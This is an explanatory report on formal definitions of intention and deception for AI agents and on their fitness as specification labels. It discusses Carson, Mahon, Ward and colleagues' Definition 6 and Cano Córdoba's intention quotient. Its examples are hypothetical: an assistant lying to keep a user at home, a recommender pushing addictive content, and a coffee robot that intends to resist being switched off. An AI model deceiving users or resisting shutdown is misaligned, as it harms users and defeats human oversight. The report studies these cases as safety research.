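# Formal definitions of intention and deception for AI agents, and whether they can serve as specification labels

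## Why "intended" and "deceived" are hard to state as labels

A formal specification is a rule about a system's behaviour, written in a logic that a program can check. Engineers build these rules from labels, which are simple statements, such as "door open", that are true or false at each moment of a run. A rule for an AI agent might also need the labels "intended the harm" and "deceived the user", which depend on what the agent believed and why it acted. Researchers have proposed several mathematical definitions of intention and deception, many of them adapted from philosophy and law. It is not yet known whether any of these definitions could serve as a label.

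Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether the corner shop is open. It is open, but the assistant answers "the shop is closed". If the assistant relied on out-of-date opening hours, it made a mistake. If it had the right hours but gave this answer so that the user would stay at home, which its objective rewards, most people would call that deception. If a developer wrote one fixed reply to every question about shops, and the assistant copied it without consulting any hours, few would say that the assistant itself deceived anyone. The assistant's words and the user's false belief are the same in all three cases, but the verdicts differ.

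### Traces and labelling functions

A trace is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run of a system. An atomic proposition, or label, is a basic true-or-false statement, and a labelling function determines which labels hold at each point of the run. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, write the labelling function as L: S → 2^AP, where S is the set of states, AP is the set of atomic propositions, and L maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. They reserve the word "trace" for the resulting sequence of label sets. An engineer who also wants labels for actions can include the current action in the state.

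For a robot in a building, the rule "never enter the room while the alarm is on" needs two labels, *enter* and *alarm*, and a way to describe time. Linear temporal logic has the operators X for "at the next step", U for "until", F for "at some point" and G for "at every point". The rule becomes G ¬(enter ∧ alarm), or "at every point, it is not the case that the robot is entering and the alarm is on". A run with the label sets {alarm}, {alarm}, {}, {enter}, followed only by empty sets, satisfies the rule. A run that begins {alarm}, {alarm, enter} violates it at the second step, whatever happens afterwards.

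This labelling function needs only a door sensor and a wire from the alarm. The rule G ¬deceived has the same form, and a checker could process it in the same way once somebody had supplied the label. The difficulty is in supplying the label. When the assistant answers the user, the state contains an open shop and the message "closed" in all three versions of the story, but the labelling function has to return *deceived* in only one of them. It therefore needs facts that the trace does not record, and which facts those are depends on what deception is.

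### Deceiving and lying

James Edwin Mahon surveys the candidate definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). The dictionary definition of "deceive", "to cause to believe what is false", is far too broad because it includes a white object that looks red under a coloured lamp and an honest speaker who has the facts wrong. The traditional definition adds two conditions about the deceiver's mind, that they cause the false belief intentionally and that they know or believe it is false.

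Thomas Carson (2010) relaxed the second of those conditions, requiring only that the deceiver intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. In one of Mahon's cases, Michael has no belief about whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. This is deception on Carson's definition but not on the traditional one. Mahon's own definition (2007) keeps the stricter requirement that the deceiver know or truly believe the belief to be false. It also covers sustaining a false belief that someone would otherwise lose, and it requires the deceiver to work by bringing about evidence. Convincing a man that vampires exist by writing a book that purports to prove it therefore counts as deception, but giving him a drug that makes him believe it does not.

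*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) takes Carson's version as the starting point for its formal definition. The shop example shows why this choice matters for machines. The mistaken assistant believes that the shop is closed, so it does not deceive under either Carson's or Mahon's definition. The assistant that aims to keep the user at home deceives under both. The scripted assistant has no view about the opening hours, just as Michael has none about the bridge. It therefore meets Carson's belief condition, and only the word "intentionally" keeps it from counting as a deceiver. It is often hard to tell whether an AI system has any view on a matter, and for such systems, whether Carson's definition applies depends almost entirely on intention.

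Lying differs from deceiving. On the traditional definition, a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner sends his interrogators to the cemetery to mislead them about a comrade's hiding place, and the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner lied, but he did not deceive them about where the man was. A lie also need not be believed, whereas "deceive" is a success verb, meaning that it applies only if the attempt works. If the user distrusts the assistant and walks to the shop anyway, the assistant may have lied but has not deceived. A checker with access to the speaker's mind could therefore decide whether *lied* applies when the sentence is spoken, but it could not decide whether *deceived* applies until it knew what the listener came to believe.

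An assistant can also deceive without lying, by saying something true that invites a false conclusion (philosophers call this a palter). If a user asks on a Saturday afternoon whether the shop is open, and it is, the assistant might reply, "plenty of shops round here close at noon". This is true but suggests that the shop is closed, so a filter that looked for false statements would miss it.

Philosophers have not settled the limits of either word. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan (1977) held that a person can deceive someone by keeping them ignorant, by leaving a false belief uncorrected, or even by misleading them unintentionally. Mahon replies that keeping someone ignorant is not deceiving them. Carson denies that a lie requires an intention to deceive. In his example, a student who has cheated denies it to a dean who already knows, because the dean punishes only those who confess.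 Carson counts the denial as a lie, even though the student has no hope of being believed.

### Intention: reasons, plans and side effects

Both definitions of deception use the word "intentionally", which is itself hard to define. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) divided the subject into the expression of an intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting. Kieran Setiya illustrates these in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) with examples from writing the entry. He intends to finish it by the end of the month, he is typing the words intentionally, and he is typing with the further intention of writing an introductory sentence. Philosophers mostly hope for a single account of all three but have not agreed on one.

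Michael Bratman's (1987) theory centers on intentions to act in the future. He treats an intention as a plan, usually a partial one, that controls conduct, resists reconsideration and guides further reasoning about means. Even a strong desire is not an intention, because desire involves no commitment to act. An agent can have such an intention before taking any step towards carrying it out, as Setiya might intend to review a book he has yet to open. Logics with an operator for intention draw heavily on this theory.

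The intention *with which* someone acts is closer to a reason than to a plan. Anscombe marked intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. The answer often names a further aim, as when someone asked "Why are you telling her the shop is closed?" replies "To keep her at home." The person need not have planned the action, since people wave to a friend without deciding to beforehand. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) formalises this notion and expressly sets aside intentions for the future. That looks like the right choice for the shop example, because the user's complaint is about why the assistant gave that answer, and it stands whether or not the assistant had planned the answer in advance.

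Another case suggests that a person can do something intentionally without intending it. Setiya, adapting an example from Anscombe, describes a man who is paid to pump water into the cistern of a house. The man discovers that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. Setiya holds that he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intended nor desired any harm. If so, defining deception as "intentionally" causing a false belief may cover more cases than defining it as causing one with the intention to do so.

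Criminal lawyers handle the same gap with a pair of terms. Ashton (2021) drew on their precedents to write definitions for machines in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*. Direct intent covers the outcomes that are the agent's reason for acting. The Model Penal Code, on which many American states have drawn, describes this as acting "purposely", with the result as one's conscious object. The result need not be pleasant or likely. An assassin who hits a target from so far away that success was very unlikely has directly intended the death, since otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. Direct intent also covers the means an agent uses. In an English case of 1960, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he had still intended to corrupt a public official.

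Oblique, or indirect, intent also includes side effects that are foreseen and nearly certain. The Law Commission for England and Wales gives the example of a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if it explodes. In English law, this can be enough for murder. The standard jury direction, from *Woollin*, requires that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and that the defendant understood this.

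Read literally, that direction would acquit a bomber with a bad detonator. If the bomb has only a one in ten chance of exploding, the deaths are far from virtually certain. Under a 1993 Law Commission draft, the question is therefore what the defendant knew would happen *if he succeeded in his purpose*. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) justifies this change on grounds of consistency, since direct intent already treats unlikely and nearly certain results alike. The legal scholar J. C. Smith argued for another exception, that nobody obliquely intends a result that it was their purpose to avoid. Under this exception, a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fire would kill the child, does not obliquely intend the grave injury he knows the fall will cause.

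Foresight here means what the accused actually foresaw. An English court ruled in 1961 that an act's natural consequences, as a reasonable person would judge them, counted as intended. The law soon abandoned that position because it brought murder too close to gross negligence.

In a variation of the shop story, an assistant earns reward for short replies. It has the correct hours, but "the shop is closed" is shorter than the true answer, which would have to mention the closing time and the side entrance. The user's false belief earns the assistant nothing, so it is a side effect, and the intent is at most oblique. In the earlier version, the objective was to keep the user at home and the false belief was the means, so the intent was direct. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention captures only direct intent. A specification that relied on it would permit the terse assistant's reply,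 and anyone who writes the label has to decide whether that is acceptable.

### Causal models, games and decision processes

The claim that the assistant chose its words *because* they would keep the user at home is causal, and most of the formal definitions use causal models. A structural causal model consists of variables, a function that determines each variable from its causes, and a probability distribution over the outside (exogenous) factors. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) follows Judea Pearl in putting all the randomness in the outside factors. The shop example can be drawn as three circles in a row, with arrows from left to right: the shop (open or closed), the message ("open" or "closed") and the user's move (go or stay). On Sunday, an outside factor opens the shop with probability 0.4. For now, the message is true, and the user goes out only if it is "open".

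A setting assigns a value to every outside factor. Two settings matter in this model, one with the shop open and one with it closed, and each determines everything that depends on those factors.

An intervention replaces the mechanism that sets a variable and leaves the other mechanisms as they are. If somebody locks the front door, the user stays home whatever the message was, and the arrow into the user's move disappears from the diagram. Merely observing that the user is at home is different. If messages are truthful, that observation proves that the shop is closed, whereas locking the door leaves the probability that it is closed at 0.6. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) places such questions on Pearl's hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactual. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened otherwise, given what did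 happen. For example, the user stayed in, but would she have gone out on hearing "open"? Answering this requires the functions themselves, since correlations in the data are not enough.

A structural causal influence model adds an agent, here the assistant. The message becomes a decision, usually drawn as a square, and no longer has a function that sets its value. A diamond represents the assistant's utility, which is 1 if the user stays and 0 otherwise, and an arrow runs to it from the user's move. The arrow from shop to message becomes dotted to show what the assistant can observe.

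A policy is the rule by which the agent maps what it observes to what it does. It supplies the function missing from the influence model, which makes the model an ordinary structural causal model again, so the setting and the policy together determine every value. Expected utility is the average of the utility over the settings, weighted by their probabilities. A truthful policy gives the assistant an expected utility of 0.6, because the user stays in only when the shop is closed. The policy "always answer 'closed'" gives it 1. Several definitions of intention compare an agent's actual policy with a reference policy, an alternative that the agent could have followed. The truthful policy is a natural choice of reference policy here.

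The other two assistants need different diagrams. For the mistaken one, the dotted arrow starts from a new circle, the listed hours, which in some settings don't match the shop. Its utility rewards accurate answers. For the scripted one, the message is a plain circle with a constant function, and the model contains no decision. In a setting where the shop is open and the listing is wrong, the shop, the message and the user's move take the same values in all three models. A model may describe the world itself or the world as the agent believes it to be, which is called the agent's subjective model. In the mistaken assistant's subjective model, the listing always matches the shop.

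So far, the user has been a mechanism that obeys messages. A structural causal game gives each of several agents its own decisions and utilities. In the game, the user's move becomes a decision, drawn as a square with a dotted arrow from the message. A second diamond, with arrows from the shop and the user's move, represents the user's utility, which is 1 for going to an open shop or staying away from a closed one, and 0 otherwise.

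A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, such that no agent could do better by changing its own policy alone. Truthful messages and a trusting user are not an equilibrium here, since the assistant would gain 0.4 by switching to "always closed". It is an equilibrium if the assistant always says "closed" and the user goes out only on hearing "open". The assistant already gets the maximum payoff of 1. The user learns nothing from a message that never varies, so she does best by staying in, for an expected payoff of 0.6 against 0.4 from going out, even though the shop is open in four runs out of ten.

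Many AI agents act more than once, and the usual model for them is the Markov decision process. At each step, the reward and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. For example, the robot outside the room can wait or enter, and an active alarm turns off at each step with probability, say, 0.5. If the robot's policy is to wait while the alarm is on and enter once it is off, every trace satisfies G ¬(enter ∧ alarm). Ward and colleagues' paper on intention covers only models with a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy for a Markov decision process.

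## Intention as the reason for choosing a policy

A causal model can be used to test whether an agent chose its policy to bring about an outcome. On this test, the agent intends the outcome if guaranteeing it anyway would make some alternative policy at least as good for the agent. Suppose an assistant answers "closed" to keep a user at home. If the user were going to stay at home whatever the assistant replied, the truthful policy would earn the assistant as much as "always closed" does, and the assistant would have no reason to prefer the false answer. The terse assistant, which earns reward for short replies, would still prefer "the shop is closed" to the longer truth.

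Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner formally defined this idea for structural causal models in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), and Ward and colleagues later revised the definition. Both versions assume that the agent maximises expected utility, because they need this assumption to work out which policy the agent would have preferred if the world had been different.

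### Affecting a variable and bringing about an outcome

In a simple version of the test, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had its action made no difference to that outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a counterexample. Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch, and he gets 50 units of utility from each death (leaving aside the risk of jail). If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so the simple version implies that he intends neither death.

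Their solution is to guarantee several outcomes at once. Let EU(a) be the agent's expected utility from action a. Let EU(a′; O′ as under a) be its expected utility from a different action a′ when the variables in the set O′ nevertheless take, in every setting, the values that a would have given them. An agent *intends to affect* the variables O by doing a if some set O′ that includes O meets two conditions:

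- EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′; O′ as under a)
- EU(a) > max EU(a′; O* as under a), for every smaller set O* inside O′

In both lines, the maximum is over the actions a′ in a reference set, REF(a), which contains the alternatives compared with a. Planting the bomb earns Louis 100. If he doesn't plant it, he earns 50 when one death is guaranteed and 100 when both are, so the smallest sufficient set contains both deaths and he intends to affect both. If he instead gets 100 from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's, guaranteeing Rufus's death alone is enough, so Sibella's death is a side effect.

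This covers variables but not their values. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second definition. An agent *intends to bring about* O = o by doing a if it intends to affect O, if o is a possible result of a, and if no other possible result o* is better for the agent:

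- EU(a; O = o) ≥ EU(a; O = o*)

For the surgeon, survival is the best possible result, so survival is what the surgeon intends to bring about.

Ward and colleagues find two faults in this second definition and illustrate both with a video recommender. The user prefers either comedy or drama, and the recommender knows which. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. The user watches anything that matches their preference and anything addictive, and the recommender earns 1 if they watch and 0 if they don't. Suppose that the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which earns the recommender even more, and that nothing it shows affects how likely this is.

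Suppose the user is awake and wants comedy with probability 0.4, is awake and wants drama with probability 0.4, and is asleep with the app on with probability 0.2. Watching awake is worth 1 and sleeping is worth 2. The addictive policy earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and "always comedy" earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. If the user were guaranteed to behave as they would under the addictive policy, "always comedy" would also earn 1.2, so the recommender intends to affect that behaviour. Because sleep is worth more than waking viewing, the recommender intends to bring about the sleep, which it cannot influence, but not the waking viewing, which was its whole reason for showing addictive content.

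### Definition 6, one condition at a time

The revised definition, numbered 6 in Ward and colleagues' paper, attaches intention to an outcome in a particular setting. The agent follows a policy π in a structural causal influence model, which here is its subjective model. It intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables O in setting e if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O and, for each variable in Y, a set of settings in which to guarantee its outcome. Setting e is in the set for every variable in O.
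2. Some alternative policy π̂ in the reference set satisfies EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂; Y as under π, in the chosen settings).
3. The inequality fails if anyone removes a variable from Y or a setting from any of the chosen sets.

The first condition uses the larger set Y to account for agents with several reasons. In one of the paper's examples, Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would be enough to make her give. Suppose each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3. Donating is then worth 6 − 3 = 3. Keeping the money is worth only 2 if one benefit is guaranteed anyway, but 4 if two are. Any pair of benefits is therefore a smallest sufficient set, and since each benefit belongs to some pair, she intends each of them. Oddly, she doesn't intend all three taken together, because two are already sufficient. The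 donation also signs her up to a newsletter, but she doesn't intend this because the newsletter is worth nothing to her and so belongs to no smallest sufficient set.

Guaranteeing an outcome in some settings but not in others requires what Ward and colleagues call a *contextual intervention*. An ordinary intervention replaces a variable's mechanism everywhere. A contextual one replaces it only in a chosen set of settings w:

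- value of Y in setting e = the guaranteed value, if e is in w
- value of Y in setting e = whatever Y's usual function gives, if e is not in w

The paper's example of a spy in an enemy navy shows why the definition must be able to guarantee an outcome in some settings and not others. The spy signals false directions so that submarines will sail into a minefield. In some settings, the signal never arrives, and a submarine picks a direction at random and hits the mines anyway. The spy intentionally causes the sinkings that follow from the signal but not the accidental ones. A definition that could only guarantee "the submarine reaches the minefield" in every setting at once would not separate them.

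The inequality in the second condition distinguishes intended effects from side effects the agent only foresees. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. The payout is worth 10 to him, and he is indifferent to the car. Burning the garage earns him 10, and leaving it alone earns 0. If the insurer were going to pay regardless, leaving the garage alone would also earn 10, so Bob intends the payout. If the car were going to be destroyed regardless, leaving the garage alone would still earn 0, so he would have the same reason to light the fire, and he does not intend the car's destruction.

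The definition needs its third condition, minimality, because guaranteeing both the payout and the car's destruction would also satisfy the inequality. Guaranteeing the payout alone is enough, so the pair is not a smallest set and the car's destruction remains a side effect. Minimality also excludes unnecessary settings. Suppose a robot surgeon's patient has a 10% chance of surviving an operation and no chance without it, and survival is worth 1. Operating then has an expected value of 0.1. Guaranteeing survival in only the settings where the operation would succeed raises the value of withholding surgery from 0 to 0.1, so the robot intends survival in those settings. Guaranteeing death in the other settings adds no value, so if the patient dies, the robot caused the death without intending it.

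All of these calculations use the agent's subjective model. A case that philosophers have debated since the 1960s shows why. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In the true model, running over the pedestrian brings about what Louis wanted, so applying the test to that model would imply that he intended the killing. In his own model, the pedestrian is a stranger whose death gains him nothing, so he does not intend the stranger's death or, by this act, his uncle's. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach the same verdict more directly, concluding that Louis did not intend the action at all because, given what he believed, he would have preferred not to hit anyone.

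### The recommender in numbers

In this version of the recommender example, the user never falls asleep and is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, so there are two settings, each with probability 0.5. The addictive policy always gets the user to watch, so it earns 1. The reference policy is "always comedy". The preferences and payoffs are from Ward and colleagues, but the figures below are this report's own application of their definition.

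| Settings in which watching is guaranteed | User who prefers comedy | User who prefers drama | Expected utility of "always comedy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | watches | does not watch | 0.5 |
| Comedy | watches | does not watch | 0.5 |
| Drama | watches | watches | 1 |
| Both | watches | watches | 1 |

The reference policy has to reach 1, which it does in the last two rows. The smaller of the two sets in those rows contains only the drama setting, so the recommender intentionally causes the user to watch when they prefer drama, but not when they prefer comedy. This makes sense as an answer to the question "Why show addictive content rather than comedy?" because a comedy fan would have watched either way.

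If the reference policy is instead "match the preference", it also earns 1, so the inequality already holds without guaranteeing any outcomes. Every non-empty set of outcomes then fails the minimality condition, so the recommender intends nothing, even though its behavior, beliefs and utility are unchanged.

### Choosing the reference policies

The test concerns an agent's reason for choosing one policy rather than another, and a recommender that is indifferent between addicting its users and serving their tastes has no such reason. This is awkward for anyone who wants a label for manipulation, because the usual complaint about addictive content is that the system could have shown people what they wanted. Small changes to the example restore the intention. If users skip one matching video in ten but never skip addictive ones, matching earns 0.9 and the addictive policy earns 1. When the addictive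 policy is compared with matching, the recommender intends users to watch in exactly those settings where they would have skipped a matching video, which have a total probability of 0.1.

Whether an agent counts as having an intention also depends on how the definition handles a reference set with several policies. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, both conditions take the maximum over the set, so adding one equally good alternative removes every intention. In Definition 6, the second condition picks out one alternative policy, and the third refers back to the same inequality. If the alternative must stay the same throughout, the recommender keeps its intention relative to "always comedy" when "match the preference" is added to the set. If the minimality check may use a different alternative, the recommender loses that intention. The wording allows both readings, so anyone implementing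 the definition would have to choose one.

A related problem arises when an agent's policy is not the best one in its own model. If any reference policy does better than the actual one, the inequality again holds with nothing guaranteed. For example, if a recommender always shows comedy and the reference policy of showing addictive content does better, the recommender intends nothing under the definition. Trained systems are seldom exactly optimal, so this could easily happen in practice.

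Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deliberately made the reference set adjustable. Kleiman-Weiner's earlier account compared an action with every alternative, which gives the wrong answer in their example of a philanthropist, Daniel. He values each school and each clinic he supports at 1, and running any programme costs him 1. His chosen programme supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, so it is worth 8 after costs. Another would support 2 schools and 5 clinics and be worth 6. If the 5 schools were guaranteed, the other programme would be worth 9, more than the chosen programme's 8, so the schools alone are a sufficient set and Daniel intends only them. If the chosen programme is instead compared only with doing nothing, guaranteeing the schools raises the value of doing nothing to 5 and guaranteeing the clinics raises it to 4, both less than 8. Guaranteeing both raises it to 9, so Daniel intends both,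 which seems right.

Doing nothing is not always the best action to compare against, however. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a bystander can save George, or save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and the trouble of any rescue subtracts 1, so saving George is worth 9 and saving the other two is worth 8.5. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he counts as intending to save George. If it also contains saving Tom and Jim, he counts as intending to protect his shoes as well, because if the shoes were guaranteed to survive, the double rescue would be worth 19 and he would choose it instead. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including both the default action and the action society considers moral, and they accept that people may disagree about which actions those are.

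In the shop example, the truthful reference policy scores 0.6 and "always closed" scores 1. If the user were guaranteed to stay in when the shop is open, the truthful policy would also score 1. The assistant therefore intends to keep her in when the shop is open, which is also when its answer is false. But if the assistant could say nothing, and the user goes out only on hearing "open", silence scores 1 too, so with silence as the reference policy the assistant intends nothing. Whoever writes the label has to decide whether the assistant owes users the truth or only has to avoid lying to them, and the causal model does not settle that.

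### Choosing the variables

The verdict also depends on which variables the model includes. In one version of the trolley problem, a trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a loop of track where it will hit one man, whose body will stop it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first use separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death. If the hit were guaranteed, the five would be saved even if the bystander did nothing, but guaranteeing only the death would not save them. The bystander therefore intends to hit the man but not to kill him. If the model instead has a single variable, "the man dies", and this is what stops the trolley, the bystander intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider this coarser model appropriate for someone who can't imagine the man surviving the collision.

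A student who studies for an exam poses a similar difficulty. Studying lowers her utility by 1 and leads to good grades, worth 10, which lead to a job, also worth 10. Guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so the grades alone are a sufficient set, and by this test she does not intend to get the job. Definition 6 gives the same result. Suppose we add a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which copies the grades and carries their value. Accomplishment and the job together now form a smallest set, so the job counts as intended, although intuitively her reasons have not changed. Labels based on this test would therefore depend on which variables the designers of the labelling function included.

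### Causes, paths and incentives

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in its subjective model. Halpern's definition of actual causation is slightly looser than "but for this, it would not have happened", because it lets us hold some other variables at their actual values when we ask whether changing the decision changes the outcome. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken even without her throw. Her throw still counts as a cause because Billy did not actually throw, and if we hold that fixed, the bottle would have survived without her throw.

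The proof uses the third condition, minimality. If the outcome in setting e would have been the same under the alternative policy, guaranteeing it in e would change nothing. One could then drop e from the chosen settings, which contradicts minimality. The result rules out the case of the sleeping viewer, since no choice of content makes the user fall asleep.

Ward and colleagues also state a stronger corollary, that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would be the same under all its policies. Suzy's case provides a counterexample. Suppose she assigns a utility of 1 to the bottle breaking and −0.5 to Billy throwing. Her utility is then 1 if she throws and 0.5 if she does not. If she does not throw, guaranteeing only that the bottle breaks leaves her utility at 0.5, guaranteeing only that Billy does not throw lowers it to 0, and guaranteeing both raises it to 1. By Definition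 6, she therefore intentionally causes the bottle to break, although it would have broken whatever she did. The theorem about actual causes is still true, provided that the proof holds Billy's not throwing fixed, but the corollary is false. If Suzy cares only about the bottle and knows that Billy will break it if she does not, both policies give her the same utility and she intends nothing. By the same reasoning, an assistant would not intend to mislead a user if it knew that a second assistant would otherwise tell the same lie, which looks like a loophole.

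The graph alone, without numerical values, can rule out intention. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the graph has a directed path from its decision, through the outcome's variable, to its utility. If no path runs from the decision to the variable, every policy gives the variable the same value and guaranteeing it changes nothing. If no path runs from the variable to the utility, guaranteeing it cannot make any policy better. Either way, the variable is not in the smallest set. In the garage fire, Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car, because no path leads from the car to his utility. Likewise, the terse assistant does not intend to affect the user's beliefs, because no path leads from those beliefs to its utility.

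Conversely, for any graph with such a path, some choice of functions and probabilities makes the agent intend the outcome. In the proof, each variable on the path copies the one before it, so a high decision leads to high utility. The agent chooses high, and every reference policy chooses low. A path therefore shows only that intention is possible. For example, if Bob felt guilty about the car and this lowered his utility by 2, the graph would gain an arrow from the car to his utility, but he would still not intend the car's destruction. Burning the garage would give him a utility of 8, while leaving it alone would give him −2 even if the car's destruction were guaranteed.

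This criterion is identical to the one for an *instrumental control incentive*, a concept from Everitt and colleagues. An agent has such an incentive over a variable if controlling that variable separately from everything else its decision affects would matter to its utility. The criterion connects intention to the instrumental goals that worry AI safety researchers, which are goals an agent pursues as a means to something else. In Ward and colleagues' example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because if any one of these steps were guaranteed, the robot could use a policy that skips it.

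Incentives and intentions can still differ. In the recommender example, both of the best policies, addicting the user and matching their taste, would lose half their value if the user behaved as though the system always showed comedy. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive over viewing, but whether it *intends* the viewing depends on the reference policy. The incentive is a property of the task, so a designer can check for it before training. Identifying the intention also requires a particular policy and the alternatives to it.

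### Ashton's seven requirements

Ashton listed conditions that a definition of intent should meet to fit criminal law. The 2021 preprint had twelve, and the version published in 2022 has seven. Ward and colleagues assess their own definition against the shorter list and claim that it meets all but one of the conditions.

| Requirement | Definition 6 |
|---|---|
| The agent must foresee that its action could cause the result | Met: the decision is an actual cause in the agent's subjective model |
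| A directly intended result may be unlikely | Met: any probability above zero is enough |
| Foresight and causation depend on the agent's own view | Met: the model is the agent's own |
| Intent does not depend on success | Claimed, since intent depends on the subjective model and not on reality |
| Necessary means to an intended end are also intended | Met, as with the coffee robot |
| Near-certain side effects can be obliquely intended | Not met |
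| Intending future actions requires commitment to them | Met: the agent commits to a whole policy |

The claim about success needs a qualification, because under Definition 6 an agent intentionally causes an outcome only in settings where it occurs. Suppose an assassin takes a shot that has a 1% chance of hitting, and the death is worth 1 to him. If the death were guaranteed in the settings where the bullet hits, not shooting would be just as good for him, so he intends the death in those settings. In the other 99%, the target lives, so he hasn't intentionally caused a death. A label that applied Definition 6 only to the actual run would therefore fail to flag nearly every attempted murder. To cover attempts, the label would have to report whether the agent intended a death in any setting he thought possible.

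There is also some disagreement about whether an agent can intend an unlikely result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find it strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win $5,000,000, and would say instead that the buyer *hopes* to. The law makes no such distinction for unlikely results, and its usage seems safer for specifying what an AI agent must not do.

Definition 6 does not meet the requirement concerning oblique intent. Bob knew that the fire would destroy Alice's car, and many people would hold that against him almost as much as if he had aimed at it. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* shows that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition has the same gap, since it implies that a man who blows up a plane for the insurance does not intend the passengers' deaths. The paper adds a definition under which an agent obliquely intends a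 side effect if it intends some outcome by its action and believes the side effect to be almost certain, given either the action alone or the action and the intended outcome together. This definition can be added to a test for direct intent, and it does not require the agent's utility function. If the agent believes the side effect is almost certain given the action alone, we need to know only that it intended some outcome, not which one. Someone still has to decide what level of certainty counts as "almost certain".

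Ashton's preprint also offers a blunter alternative in its definition of direct intent. If the agent could have chosen an action less likely to cause a result, that counts as evidence that the agent aimed at the result. By that standard, Bob directly intended to destroy the car, because he could have left the garage alone. The clause covers cases like Bob's by treating almost every foreseen and avoidable side effect as a goal, and Ashton concedes that a very cautious autonomous car following it might never leave the garage.

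Definition 6 meets the requirement about commitment only because it covers a single decision, such as the choice of a whole policy before the first step. Ward and colleagues leave models with several decisions to future work. The test can show that an assistant chose its policy in order to keep a user at home, but it cannot represent an assistant that forms or abandons this aim halfway through a conversation. One could pick a reference policy that copies the original up to, say, the fifth step and departs from it afterwards, which would at least narrow the question to what the agent intended from that point on. The definition still would not give a verdict at every step of a trace, which a labelling function must do.

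## Graded measures of intentional behaviour

After an autonomous car hits someone, investigators may have a record of the crash and a copy of the driving software, but they seldom have a utility function to put into Definition 6. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) propose a measure for this situation in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*. They model the car and its surroundings as a Markov decision process and compare the car's policy with the policies that would have made the collision most and least likely. They treat the resulting number at each state of a run as a degree of evidence that the car was trying to cause the collision.

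### The intention quotient and the scope of agency

The event under investigation is a set of states, such as all those in which the car hits a pedestrian. For each state s in the run, a probabilistic model checker (a program that computes exact probabilities in a Markov decision process) calculates three probabilities of eventually reaching the event. P_actual is the probability under the agent's own policy, while P_best and P_worst are the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy in a comparison set achieves. "Best" means most likely to reach the event, even when the event is bad.

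- Scope of agency: σ(s) = P_best(s) − P_worst(s)
- Intention quotient: ρ(s) = (P_actual(s) − P_worst(s)) / (P_best(s) − P_worst(s))

If the best policy reaches the event with probability 0.9, the worst with probability 0.1 and the agent's own with probability 0.7, the scope is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75.

A perfectly informed agent whose only goal was the event would have a quotient of 1 everywhere. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends the measure, gives three kinds of reasons why real agents fall short of this. Training may stop before the policy is optimal, the agent may be balancing several goals, or its model of the environment may be slightly wrong.

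The scope indicates how much weight a quotient deserves. If the best policy reaches the event with probability 0.52 and the worst with probability 0.50, even a quotient of 1 means only that the agent made the event slightly more likely. Over a whole trace, the scope is therefore a plain average, and the quotient is an average weighted by scope:

- σ(trace) = (sum of σ(s)) / (number of states)
- ρ(trace) = (sum of σ(s) × ρ(s)) / (sum of σ(s))

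Suppose the state in the example above is followed by one where the best probability is 0.95 and the worst and actual probabilities are both 0.85. This second state has a scope of 0.1 and a quotient of 0. Weighting each state's quotient by its scope gives a quotient for the trace of (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.9, or about 0.67. An unweighted average would be 0.375. The scope for the trace is the average of the two scopes, 0.45.

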